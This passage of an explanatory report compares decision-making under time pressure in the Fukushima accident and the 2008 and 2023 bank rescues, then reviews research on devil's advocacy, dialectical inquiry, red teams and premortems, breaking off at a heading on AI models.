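The Investigation Committee checked recordings of TEPCO's video conferences. Some remarks were consistent with a full withdrawal. At 19:55 an executive asked when "all the people" would leave, and at 20:20 Shimizu said that nobody had yet decided on the "final evacuation." Other remarks were consistent with a partial withdrawal. Through the night, staff asked for more experts, arranged for a fire engine and planned to reconnect the power on 16 March or later. The head of the regulator had also understood Shimizu to mean that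 only some of the workers would leave.

Officials in Kan's office argued that a company president would not phone ministers at night about a partial evacuation. The committee answered that Kan and Edano had scolded Shimizu days earlier for telling them too little. It could not confirm a plan for full withdrawal or establish exactly what Shimizu had said. Yoshida called the discussions in Tokyo "absurd," according to *Mao Yoshida the former chief of Fukushima power plant no.1 died* (2014), and insisted that his workers had not run away.

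Early on 15 March, after a loud noise near Unit 4, about 650 workers left for Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant in the area, and roughly 70 stayed. The Asahi Shimbun's *The Fukushima Nuclear Accident as Told by Plant Manager Masao Yoshida* (2014) treated this as a breach of Yoshida's orders, but the newspaper withdrew the charge that September. The New York Times' *Fukushima Workers Who Fled May Have Received Garbled Orders, Reports Say* (2014) explains that other excerpts from Yoshida's testimony suggest the workers thought they were following orders. Vague wording had misled both ministers and workers within a few hours.

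### Three readings of the intervention

Yoichi Funabashi, who led the foundation behind the independent commission, thought that Kan "saved Japan" by storming into TEPCO, according to Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster*. Funabashi granted that Kan had lapses, and the commission criticized much of his earlier meddling. The case for Funabashi's view is that nobody in Tokyo could be sure what TEPCO would do, and Edano feared a chain of explosions that would make Tokyo uninhabitable. Even a small chance that the company would leave justified a firm refusal, which had almost no downside.

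The Japan Times (2012) reported that TEPCO blamed the politicians for deepening the chaos with requests that were out of touch with conditions at the plant. The company had an interest in saying so, but the Diet's commission reached a similar view. It concluded that Kan's office had distracted the staff on site and confused the chain of command, and it did not accept that Kan had prevented a full withdrawal. Takekuro's call is the best evidence for this view, since a TEPCO employee nearly stopped the water because of what he guessed the prime minister wanted.

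The government's committee found that the intervention had less effect, whether helpful or harmful. It also criticized the intervention, but found that Yoshida had usually reached the same conclusion before advice arrived from Tokyo. On several occasions, however, the advice conflicted with his plans and TEPCO followed it. At Unit 3 on 13 March, for example, workers had prepared to pump seawater but switched to fresh water after a call from TEPCO staff at the prime minister's office.

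Kan's office stepped in partly because the official channels had failed, so authority moved upward without the deliberate decision that many crisis plans assume. At about 17:00 on the first day, the head of the regulator could not tell Kan where the plant's emergency generators were. TEPCO reported an emergency at 16:45, but the government did not declare one until 19:03, after ministers had looked for legal texts and Kan had attended a meeting of party leaders. Under the law, a local headquarters near the plant was supposed to take charge, but nobody completed the paperwork to give it the authority. Its staff eventually assumed they had it and acted anyway. TEPCO's president was stranded in western Japan until the next morning, and its chairman was abroad. Kan and his advisers learned of the first explosion from television.

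The joint headquarters was therefore the most useful thing Kan did. TEPCO's offices already had a video link to the plant, so officials there could hear Yoshida and ask questions without calling him away to the telephone. They could have done this on the first evening, which would have removed much of the reason for Kan's visit to the plant and probably prevented the misunderstanding over withdrawal.

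### Fixed before the wave came

In 2008 TEPCO engineers calculated that a large earthquake off Fukushima could send water 15.7 meters high onto the site, where the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 meters. Yoshida ran the headquarters department that handled the estimates at the time. TEPCO asked a society of civil engineers to study the question. In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), the company calls the calculation a hypothetical exercise and says that no Japanese institute had foreseen an earthquake as large as the one in 2011. The International House of Japan (2026) reviews evidence from later trials that shows how executives put off protective work.

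TEPCO's defense concerns how likely such a wave was. But a study group from the regulator and a government safety organization had already found that water one meter above ground level would disable much of the electrical equipment, a result TEPCO called unsurprising. Knowing this, the company could have moved some batteries and a generator uphill without settling the argument about earthquakes.

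Other choices left people with less time and fewer options in March. The Nuclear Safety Commission had decided years earlier that planning for a long loss of power was unnecessary. Nobody on shift had ever used Unit 1's condenser in a real emergency. Hatamura thought the drills had been completely inadequate, and said TEPCO appeared not to have considered that one disaster could strike several reactors at once. The local headquarters had no filters against radioactive dust and ran short of food, water and fuel, so its staff had to leave on 15 March. NAIIC called the accident "profoundly manmade." In his foreword to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, blamed a widespread assumption that such an accident was unthinkable in Japan.

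A smaller set of failures occurred during the accident itself: the control room's doubts about the condenser did not get through, Shimizu explained himself badly, and the operators of Unit 3 turned off a pump before they knew that anything could replace it. Even these had earlier causes. For example, the crew had not practiced running the condenser, which made them less likely to report clearly that it had stopped.

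### The same company, twelve kilometers south

Fukushima Daini had four reactors running when the earthquake struck. The tsunami flooded less of the site than at Daiichi, but it disabled the pumps that carried heat out to sea at three of the four reactors. One outside power line survived, so the control rooms kept their lights and instruments. The manager, Naohiro Masuda, could see which reactor was heating up fastest, and he changed the order of repairs as the readings changed. About 200 workers laid some nine kilometers of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day. All four reactors had reached cold shutdown by the morning of 15 March.

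Electrical power seems to explain more of the difference between Daiichi and Daini than leadership does, although Masuda deserves credit for his leadership at Daini. Yoshida was in charge of all six reactors at Daiichi, and Units 5 and 6 escaped damage. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived the flood, and workers ran a line from it to Unit 5. Both reactors had been shut down for inspection and were producing less heat, which made them easier to cool.

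Unit 3 is the best place to compare judgment at Daiichi with judgment at Daini, because its operators still had some battery power and a working pump. Worried that the pump would break as its steam supply weakened, they turned it off at 2:42 on 13 March, expecting to open relief valves and use a fire pump. The valves did not open, and the emergency center learned of the problem more than an hour later. The reactor got no water until 9:25. The Investigation Committee's *II. The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* describes how staff at Daini checked that the next source of water would work before they gave up the one they had. Later analyses suggest that Unit 3's pump was already delivering little water, so the same check might not have saved the reactor. But it would have taken a few minutes, and the operators would have learned about the valves while the pump was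 still running.

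## Weekend rescue decisions in the 2008 financial crisis and in 2023

Regulators dealing with a failing bank usually know almost to the hour how long they have, because the bank will run out of cash when its creditors can next demand it, which in practice is when the markets open. At Fukushima, by contrast, nobody could say how long the water in a reactor would last.

### Why a failing bank cannot wait

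Banks borrow for short periods and hold assets that take a long time to sell. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, including $10 billion in cash, and owes $90 billion, of which lenders can demand $60 billion at once. If they all do, the bank must raise $50 billion by selling assets. If it gets only 80 cents on the dollar because it is selling in a hurry, it has to sell $62.5 billion worth. That leaves $27.5 billion to cover the $30 billion it still owes, so a bank that was solvent on Friday could be insolvent by Monday. Lenders who withdraw early are repaid in full, which gives anyone with doubts good reason to withdraw first.

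Investment banks were vulnerable to runs in 2008 because they relied on repos, very short-term loans backed by securities, which lenders could decline to renew. A weekend interrupts a run, giving officials about two days between the New York close on Friday and the opening of Asian markets on Sunday evening, New York time.

| Firm | Time officials had | Legal power they used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
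| Bear Stearns, March 2008 | One night, then a weekend | Emergency loans against collateral | Sale to JPMorgan Chase |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Friday evening to Sunday night | None that could save the parent company, officials later said | Bankruptcy |
| AIG, September 2008 | About two days after Lehman failed | Emergency loan against collateral | Government rescue |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | Thursday night to Sunday evening | Exception to the limits on deposit insurance | Full protection for depositors |
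| Credit Suisse, March 2023 | Wednesday noon to Sunday evening | Emergency ordinance | Sale to UBS |

### Bear Stearns

On the evening of Thursday, 13 March 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised investment banks, told the Federal Reserve that Bear Stearns would have to file for bankruptcy in the morning. Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described what followed in his testimony *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* three weeks later (Geithner, 2008). His examiners spent the night going through the firm's books. At 5:00 a.m. officials agreed on an overnight loan, made through JPMorgan Chase, to keep Bear Stearns open until the weekend. The $13 billion loan was repaid on Monday with nearly $4 million in interest.

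The law left few options for the weekend. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to almost any firm in "unusual and exigent circumstances," but the loan had to be secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank that made it. The Fed could not buy shares, and Geithner was unwilling to guarantee the firm's debts or lend without limit while customers fled. The remaining option was a sale, and only JPMorgan was willing to guarantee Bear Stearns's short-term debts. On Sunday morning JPMorgan's executives became more worried about what they were buying, so the Fed agreed to lend $30 billion against Bear Stearns assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns* gives the sale price as $2 a share, about 1.5 per cent of the share price a year earlier.

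The contract was written in a hurry, and within days the lawyers found problems in JPMorgan's guarantee. On 24 March the parties signed a new agreement with a clearer guarantee and a higher share price. JPMorgan also agreed to take the first $1 billion of any loss on the Fed's loan. They could repair the deal because everyone still wanted it to go through.

### Six months to prepare for Lehman

After Bear Stearns collapsed, Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Geithner saw Lehman Brothers as the next big worry. They had six months to prepare before the September weekend when they had to decide its fate. *September 2008*, a chapter in the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, describes how they used that time.

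The Fed had created the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, a standing source of loans for investment banks, during the Bear Stearns weekend, and the facility helped Lehman through the spring. In regulators' stress tests, Lehman and Merrill Lynch did worst of the four large investment banks. In July a New York Fed official proposed moving Lehman's hard-to-sell assets into a separate company financed largely by the Fed, but the plan was never carried out.

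Officials knew much less about what a bankruptcy would do. In August Patrick Parkinson, an economist at the Fed, tried to plan for one and found that regulators did not know who was on the other side of Lehman's derivatives contracts or when payments would fall due. New York Fed officials were reluctant to ask for the master agreements because the request would send a "huge negative signal," and even an industry working group might "spook the market." In September Parkinson was still circulating a draft letter asking for the information.

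Their worry was reasonable, since visible planning for a bank's failure can help cause it. But the Fed could have asked every investment bank the same questions in April, when the collapse of Bear Stearns was an obvious reason to ask. By late summer, any question about Lehman looked like a sign that the bank was in trouble.

### The Lehman weekend

On Wednesday, 10 September, New York Fed staff drafted a plan to gather the heads of the big banks and give them until the Asian markets opened to find a private rescue, according to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner's report, *Excerpts from Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010). Staff would decide the most the Fed would lend, but would not tell the banks it was willing to lend. CNNMoney's *Three days that shook the world* (2008) reports that at 6:15 on Friday evening Paulson told the assembled executives there would be no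 bailout. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, later confirmed that this public position was a bargaining strategy to make the banks pay. The SEC's chairman thought most of those present probably understood that.

Officials pursued two possible buyers for Lehman at once. Bank of America would not buy it without government help, and agreed that weekend to buy Merrill Lynch instead. The British bank Barclays was still interested, and the other banks agreed to put up at least $20 billion to finance the Lehman assets that Barclays did not want.

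The Barclays deal collapsed on Sunday because the New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale was complete, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. Under British rules, the guarantee needed a shareholder vote, which would take a month or two. The British regulator said it first heard of the guarantee on Saturday night. Yet Wednesday's draft had listed shareholder approval and the consent of foreign regulators among the issues to settle before the meeting. Asking earlier might only have brought an earlier refusal, since the British finance minister, Alistair Darling, objected to the risk itself, but a refusal on Thursday would have left three days to look for another solution.

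By then the bargaining position had become hard to abandon. Paulson's chief of staff wrote on Sunday that there was "no way in hell Paulson could blink now." Baxter told Lehman's representatives that the parent company should file for bankruptcy by midnight, and it filed at 1:45 on Monday morning. The Fed kept lending to Lehman's New York trading subsidiary so that it could wind down. On Monday Baxter learned that the London subsidiary had depended on cash sent from New York, which the bankruptcy had cut off. Officials could have learned of this routine arrangement at any time since March.

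### Did Lehman have enough collateral?

Bernanke has said since October 2008 that Lehman did not have enough collateral for the loan it needed, so saving it would have broken the law. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* disputes this (Ball, 2016). Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion at the end of August 2008. Other financial institutions thought it overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion. That puts its equity between $13 billion and minus $2 billion, so it was close to the line between solvent and insolvent.

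Ball argues that Lehman could still have had plenty of collateral to pledge even on that line, because $115 billion of its debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year. He first considers an extreme run in which Lehman had to repay all its other debt at once, then estimates what it would probably have needed for some weeks or months. His later chapter, *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (Ball, 2018), lowers both figures in the second estimate.

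| Case | Cash needed | Assets to pledge | Fall in asset value that would wipe out the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme run | $455 billion | $570 billion | 20% |
| Likely need, 2016 estimate | $88 billion | At least $131 billion | 33% |
| Likely need, 2018 estimate | $84 billion | At least $114 billion | 26% |

The officials' strongest reply is that they would have been lending into a run. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the money would have gone to the creditors who left first, Lehman would have failed anyway, and taxpayers would have lost tens of billions of dollars. Paulson feared that emergency aid would drive away Lehman's clients. Bernanke also thought the firm was very likely insolvent. The Commission noted that if Lehman's real estate had lost half its value, which the Commission considered likely, the loss would have wiped out the firm's reported capital.

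In Ball's extreme case, Lehman's assets would on paper have covered the Fed's loan even if every creditor who could leave had done so. But that loan would have been $455 billion, about half the Fed's balance sheet at the time, and nobody knows what the assets would have sold for. His smaller estimates are more realistic, but he made them years later, and they depend on how fast creditors would have left a firm that the Fed was openly supporting. Valukas reports that a trial run by Lehman on Monday morning found at least $72 billion of securities eligible for the Fed's facility. That is less than Ball estimates Lehman needed, but the full amount may have been higher.

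Ball is more convincing about how officials made the decision. In *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support* (Ball, 2018), he finds almost no discussion of collateral or legal authority before Lehman's bankruptcy. The Commission asked Bernanke for the size of the collateral shortfall in dollars, but it never got a figure, and the Fed gave it no written analysis. In an email that Sunday, Bernanke mentioned about $12 billion of new capital from private firms, which he understood would not be enough, but this was capital rather than collateral for a loan. In his first testimony after the bankruptcy, on 23 September, he did not mention collateral and said that investors had had time to prepare. He later said he regretted not being more straightforward.

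Bernanke says the New York Fed reported the shortfall to him, and officials in a hurry may settle things by telephone without writing them down. But Baxter testified that the Fed never seriously considered a loan to the parent company. The Commission concluded that officials had several reasons for letting Lehman fail, including the lack of a buyer, uncertainty about losses, political reaction and a mistaken belief that the damage would be manageable, and that they offered the legal argument afterwards. If so, the main defect, even if a loan was in fact impossible, was that nobody worked out whether one was possible while there was still time to make it.

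### AIG, two days later

On Friday evening the head of Citigroup had asked whether the bankers would also discuss AIG, a huge insurer that was running short of cash. Geithner replied, "Let's focus on Lehman." The Fed did not supervise AIG and was much less prepared to deal with it. On Monday, at the officials' request, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs tried to organize a private loan for AIG but failed.

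The Fed's interest-rate committee met on Tuesday morning, 16 September. Geithner missed the meeting to deal with AIG, according to the transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) reports that the committee's members had not yet grasped the scale of the crisis. The transcripts are better evidence of what they expected than Bernanke's later statement that they never doubted Lehman's failure would be a calamity. That evening the Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government's total commitment eventually reached about $180 billion, according to BuzzFeed's *Fed Transcripts Reveal Who Knew 2008 Was Going To Be A Disaster*.

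Paulson told the examiner that the two cases differed because AIG owned regulated insurance companies with real value, while Lehman had no hard assets to lend against. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, answered that Lehman could also have pledged whole businesses, such as its asset manager, Neuberger Berman. The Fed was satisfied with AIG's insurance companies as collateral within about two days, even though they had no daily market price, which weakens the idea that there was too little time to judge Lehman's collateral. By then officials had also seen what Lehman's bankruptcy was doing to the markets, which may have changed how much risk they would accept.

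At the same Tuesday meeting, Bernanke said the government should ideally decide before a crisis when and on what terms it will step in, according to American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows*. He had no such structure.

### Silicon Valley Bank

After 2008 the United States, Switzerland and other countries required large banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, which set out how the authorities could wind up or restructure the bank without a panic. The first serious tests of these plans came in March 2023.

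Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, announced on Wednesday, 8 March 2023, that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. On Thursday depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday, which together made up about four-fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed it on Friday morning without waiting for the weekend.

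When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, about 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. On Friday the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said that uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week. It tried to sell the bank over the weekend but received no acceptable bid. By Sunday evening officials feared runs on other banks and promised every depositor full access to their money on Monday. The FDIC normally has to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank. Setting that rule aside required a two-thirds vote of both its board and the Federal Reserve's board, and the agreement of the Treasury secretary after consulting the president.

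Silicon Valley Bank's resolution plan played little part in these events. The bank had filed its first plan with the FDIC in December 2022, and rules adopted in 2019 had spared its parent company from filing another with the Fed. A practical test of the bank's ability to borrow from the Fed might have helped more. The Fed's own review, published in April 2023, found that the bank had not run such a test in 2022 and lacked the right collateral arrangements. On the night of the run, it could not move assets to the Fed quickly enough. The review criticized the bank's managers, and also supervisors who saw problems but acted too slowly.

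### Credit Suisse

Swiss officials had far more time to prepare. In October 2022 rumors on social media led customers to withdraw more than 100 billion Swiss francs from Credit Suisse within weeks. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) describes what the authorities did from then on. The finance ministry, the central bank and the financial regulator, FINMA, considered five options: recovery, a takeover, restructuring, bankruptcy and temporary state ownership. In November FINMA and American and British regulators rehearsed the restructuring with live data. By mid-January Credit Suisse had followed FINMA's orders to list four possible buyers and prepare a data room for them.

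On Wednesday, 15 March 2023, the chairman of Credit Suisse's Saudi shareholder said it would invest no more, and the run on the bank resumed. Officials met at noon, gave themselves until Sunday evening, and approached UBS, Switzerland's other giant bank. UBS negotiated mostly with the authorities and hardly at all with Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's chairman learned of the offer of 1 billion francs on Saturday evening, and his bank called the terms unacceptable. Officials told him they would have to liquidate the bank without a deal, and they increased the state guarantees so that UBS would pay more. The final price was 3 billion francs.

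FINMA had coordinated its restructuring plan for Credit Suisse with foreign regulators, and the plan was ready to sign on Saturday evening. The authorities kept it as a fallback, partly because they thought it risky. According to the inquiry, Swiss officials also had the impression their foreign counterparts expected a serious meltdown if the bank went into liquidation. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said a few days later that following the official plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

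The preparations still helped. Officials had first sounded out UBS about a takeover in October, and the restructuring plan gave them an alternative if the talks failed. They had also drafted a state guarantee for central bank loans. The guarantee should already have been in law, since an international body had recommended it in 2016 and both FINMA and the central bank wanted it by 2018. Instead, the government had to create it by emergency ordinance on the second day of the acute crisis.

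Fear of leaks weakened the preparation, as it had with Lehman. In the autumn the then finance minister briefed the rest of the cabinet without written papers, and an extraordinary cabinet meeting planned for 4 November did not take place. Credit Suisse passed up emergency loans three times that autumn, partly because of how borrowing would look. Since January, officials had been estimating what each option would cost the economy, but the cabinet heard the estimates only on Saturday, 18 March, and only orally. If UBS had walked away, ministers would have had one day to choose among options they had barely studied. The inquiry could not establish which option they would have chosen. Nobody took minutes of the steering committee's meetings in the last three days.

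The Parliamentary Investigation Committee judged UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse appropriate in the circumstances, and the Swiss Parliament (2024) held Credit Suisse's leadership responsible for the bank's collapse. Markets calmed, and UBS gave up the state guarantees in August 2023 without using the one for losses. This good outcome may have made the decision look safer than it was, since the authorities had made 257 billion francs available.

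Some problems caused by the haste appeared later. The competition authority heard about the merger on Friday, 17 March, and could not examine it properly in the time left, though the deal left Switzerland with a single global bank. The emergency ordinance also let FINMA order Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss federal court ruled that this order had no sound legal basis, and FINMA appealed.

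## Tests of devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry, red teams and premortems

Before Lehman failed, nobody at the Fed worked out whether a loan to the bank was possible. Four well-known procedures are meant to prevent such gaps by making sure someone questions the plan. In devil's advocacy, the group assigns someone to attack the plan it favors. In dialectical inquiry, two sides debate plans built on opposite assumptions. A red team is a separate group assigned to challenge a plan or play the adversary. In a premortem, the team imagines the plan has already failed and lists the reasons.

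### Running each method in an hour

Gary Klein, who interviewed the fire commanders, developed the premortem. *The Pre-Mortem*, a National Weather Service handout based on his 2003 book, allows about an hour for it, including three minutes in which people write alone. The other timings below are only suggestions for dividing the hour in a group of five to eight people.

| Minutes | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry | Red team | Premortem |
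|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Half the group writes a plan and the assumptions behind it | Half the group writes a plan and the assumptions behind it | The planners brief outsiders on the plan and its aims | The leader goes over the plan, then announces that it has failed completely |
| 15–30 | The other half lists everything wrong with the plan and offers no alternative | The other half writes plausible opposite assumptions and builds a second plan on them | The outsiders work out alone how an opponent or bad luck could defeat the plan | Everyone writes reasons for three minutes, then each person reads out one at a time |
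| 30–45 | The critics present, and the planners answer or revise | Both halves present and argue over which assumptions hold up | The outsiders report to the person who will decide | The group picks the two or three worst problems and changes the plan |
| 45–60 | The critics check the revision, and the leader decides | The whole group writes a plan from the assumptions that are left | The planners reply, and the decider orders changes | The group sets a time to deal with the other problems |

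Writing down the assumptions gives the two sides specific claims to argue about. In October 1962, supporters of a blockade could have written that Khrushchev would use the extra time to find a way out. The other side would then have based its plan on the assumption that he would use it to finish the missiles. Kennedy's advisers did something similar when they split into groups and criticized each other's drafts.

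A premortem can be quick. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe how a team of six, designing a device to connect library patrons with computer tutors, ran two premortems in an hour and a half. Members had two minutes to write reasons the project might fail and two to write solutions. The team listed 30 ways the project could fail and 33 remedies, 15 of which no member had thought of before. We don't know how many an ordinary meeting would have produced.

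### Debate or consensus

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with a consensus approach, in which members talk openly until they agree. Groups using either debate method produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to work together again, which matters when the same people must carry out the decision.

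Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with what its members produced alone. Groups that used a debate method did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This is a weak test, since a group could beat its average member simply by following one of its better members.

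Other experiments have produced conflicting results about which debate method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, but the groups using it took longer to plan. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran companies in a computer game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term planning and more satisfied participants than either devil's advocacy or consensus. People may resent an argument less when they expect to live with the results over many rounds of a game.

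Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. But much of this research used a comparison that is easier to beat than an open discussion among well-informed people. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe the usual alternative as an expert-based approach without conflict, in which the decider gets advice that nobody has challenged.

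Disagreement looks less helpful outside the laboratory. De Dreu and Weingart's analysis found that teams with more conflict over their work tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. These were correlations, and failing may lead teams to argue more. Still, the result suggests that debate in real teams may not stay as orderly as it does in an experiment.

### Assigned and real dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that people respond less to a critic who is playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she and her colleagues tested this. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others in the group also favored a low amount. In some groups, a third person argued for a high amount. Participants heard either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had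 asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers wrote all the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed more support for the view they already held. Since the arguments were identical, the difference came from what participants believed about the person making them.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups with a real dissenter came up with more solutions, and better ones, than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. This held whether the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know what the advocate thought. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains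 that a person can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a lone dissenter frees others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

Groups can get real dissent by choosing members who already disagree. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested this in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who worked on an investment decision in groups of three. Groups usually look for information that supports the option they prefer. Including a member who preferred a different option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

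A larger experiment tested whether disagreement also leads to the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially favored the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when no member initially favored the right candidate, because they discussed the facts more intensively and with less bias.

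Stasser and Titus found no benefit when members were initially split between two weaker candidates. The later result gives more reason to think disagreement alone can help, though how much may depend on the task.

Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one, while Schwenk mostly compared an assigned critic with none, so both results can be true and devil's advocacy may still be useful. A leader could therefore ask each adviser for a private opinion before the meeting, invite anyone who disagrees to argue their case, and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody disagrees. The private opinions also show whether the advisers really agree. This takes little time if the leader has already chosen advisers who tend to see things differently, but finding such people at short notice would be difficult.

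### What the premortem improves

The best-known figure about premortems comes from Klein's own Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. Citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, the article reports that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%."

Collins reports in *The premortem* that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might happen. In their study, Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. A team that would have listed ten dangers might list thirteen, but the extra three could be either important or padding.

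Collins also describes a 2010 experiment in which Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, each using one of five methods. The premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

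Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. A sound plan can also lose support it deserves, which could add to decision inertia in an emergency.

The second experiment, by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016, came closer to measuring the quality of a plan. They put 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo and recommend changes. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Senior faculty members judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both plausible and original, suggested better changes, and were more likely to spot the serious problems that the real project had missed.

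Newer studies are less encouraging about whether people act on the problems they identify. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with a total of 2,345 participants. People predicted basketball playoff results, played fantasy football, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they blamed more of the imagined failure on things they could not control, such as luck or the weather. They did no more than the others to improve their results. Participants worked alone on their own goals, and a group might be better at noticing excuses.

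*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, during a year-long project to make a video game. Teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons the project might fail and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs. A chair could keep the meeting open until the group has changed the plan or written down why it won't.

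Groups may not need to meet for the first step of a premortem, listing reasons the plan failed. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), students evaluated a university's plan for a security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their password. In the first experiment, with 53 students, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan by 0.81 standard deviations more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In the second, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in groups, and confidence fell by about the same amount in both conditions. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference between working alone and in groups, but a leader who can't assemble everyone could still ask them to send in their reasons.

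Practitioners are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and judged the method very efficient at identifying risks. But the reviewers were evaluating a practice their own industry had adopted, and a count of risks does not establish how many would have caused problems.

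### Red teams and intelligence analysts

Red teams have less evidence from controlled studies than the other three methods. A fair test would send some plans to a red team, hold back similar ones, and compare the results. Governments rarely have enough similar plans to do this, and they often keep both the plans and the criticism secret. When a red team finds a flaw and the planners fix it, nobody can observe how the original plan would have turned out.

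According to the National Weather Service handout, Klein objects that red teams are outsiders, use a lot of resources and seldom meet more than once. He was promoting a rival method, but red teams do use a lot of resources, and outsiders need time to learn a plan that the planners already know. However, outsiders have no stake in the plan and don't have to work with the planners afterwards. They may have the same problem as a devil's advocate if the planners think they object only because it is their job.

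Researchers have tested some of the structured techniques that intelligence agencies teach, including the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts using this technique list every plausible explanation, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and reject the explanations that the evidence contradicts most. The technique is meant to stop them from favoring their first idea.

In an experiment published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or to work as they liked. The analysts who used the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias toward a favored explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

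Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami had found something similar in 2018, when analysts trained in the technique estimated probabilities slightly less accurately than untrained colleagues. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts worked much better, cutting the average error by 61 per cent.

For example, suppose three analysts put the chance of an attack at 70, 40 and 40 per cent, and the chance of no attack at 50, 40 and 60 per cent. Dividing each analyst's estimate for an attack by the sum of that analyst's two estimates gives 58, 50 and 40 per cent, which average 49 per cent. This correction is simpler than the one the researchers used, but it shows how little time the arithmetic takes.

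Short training may also help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. Officials could complete the training well before a crisis, but its effect may wear off.

### AI models in the discussion

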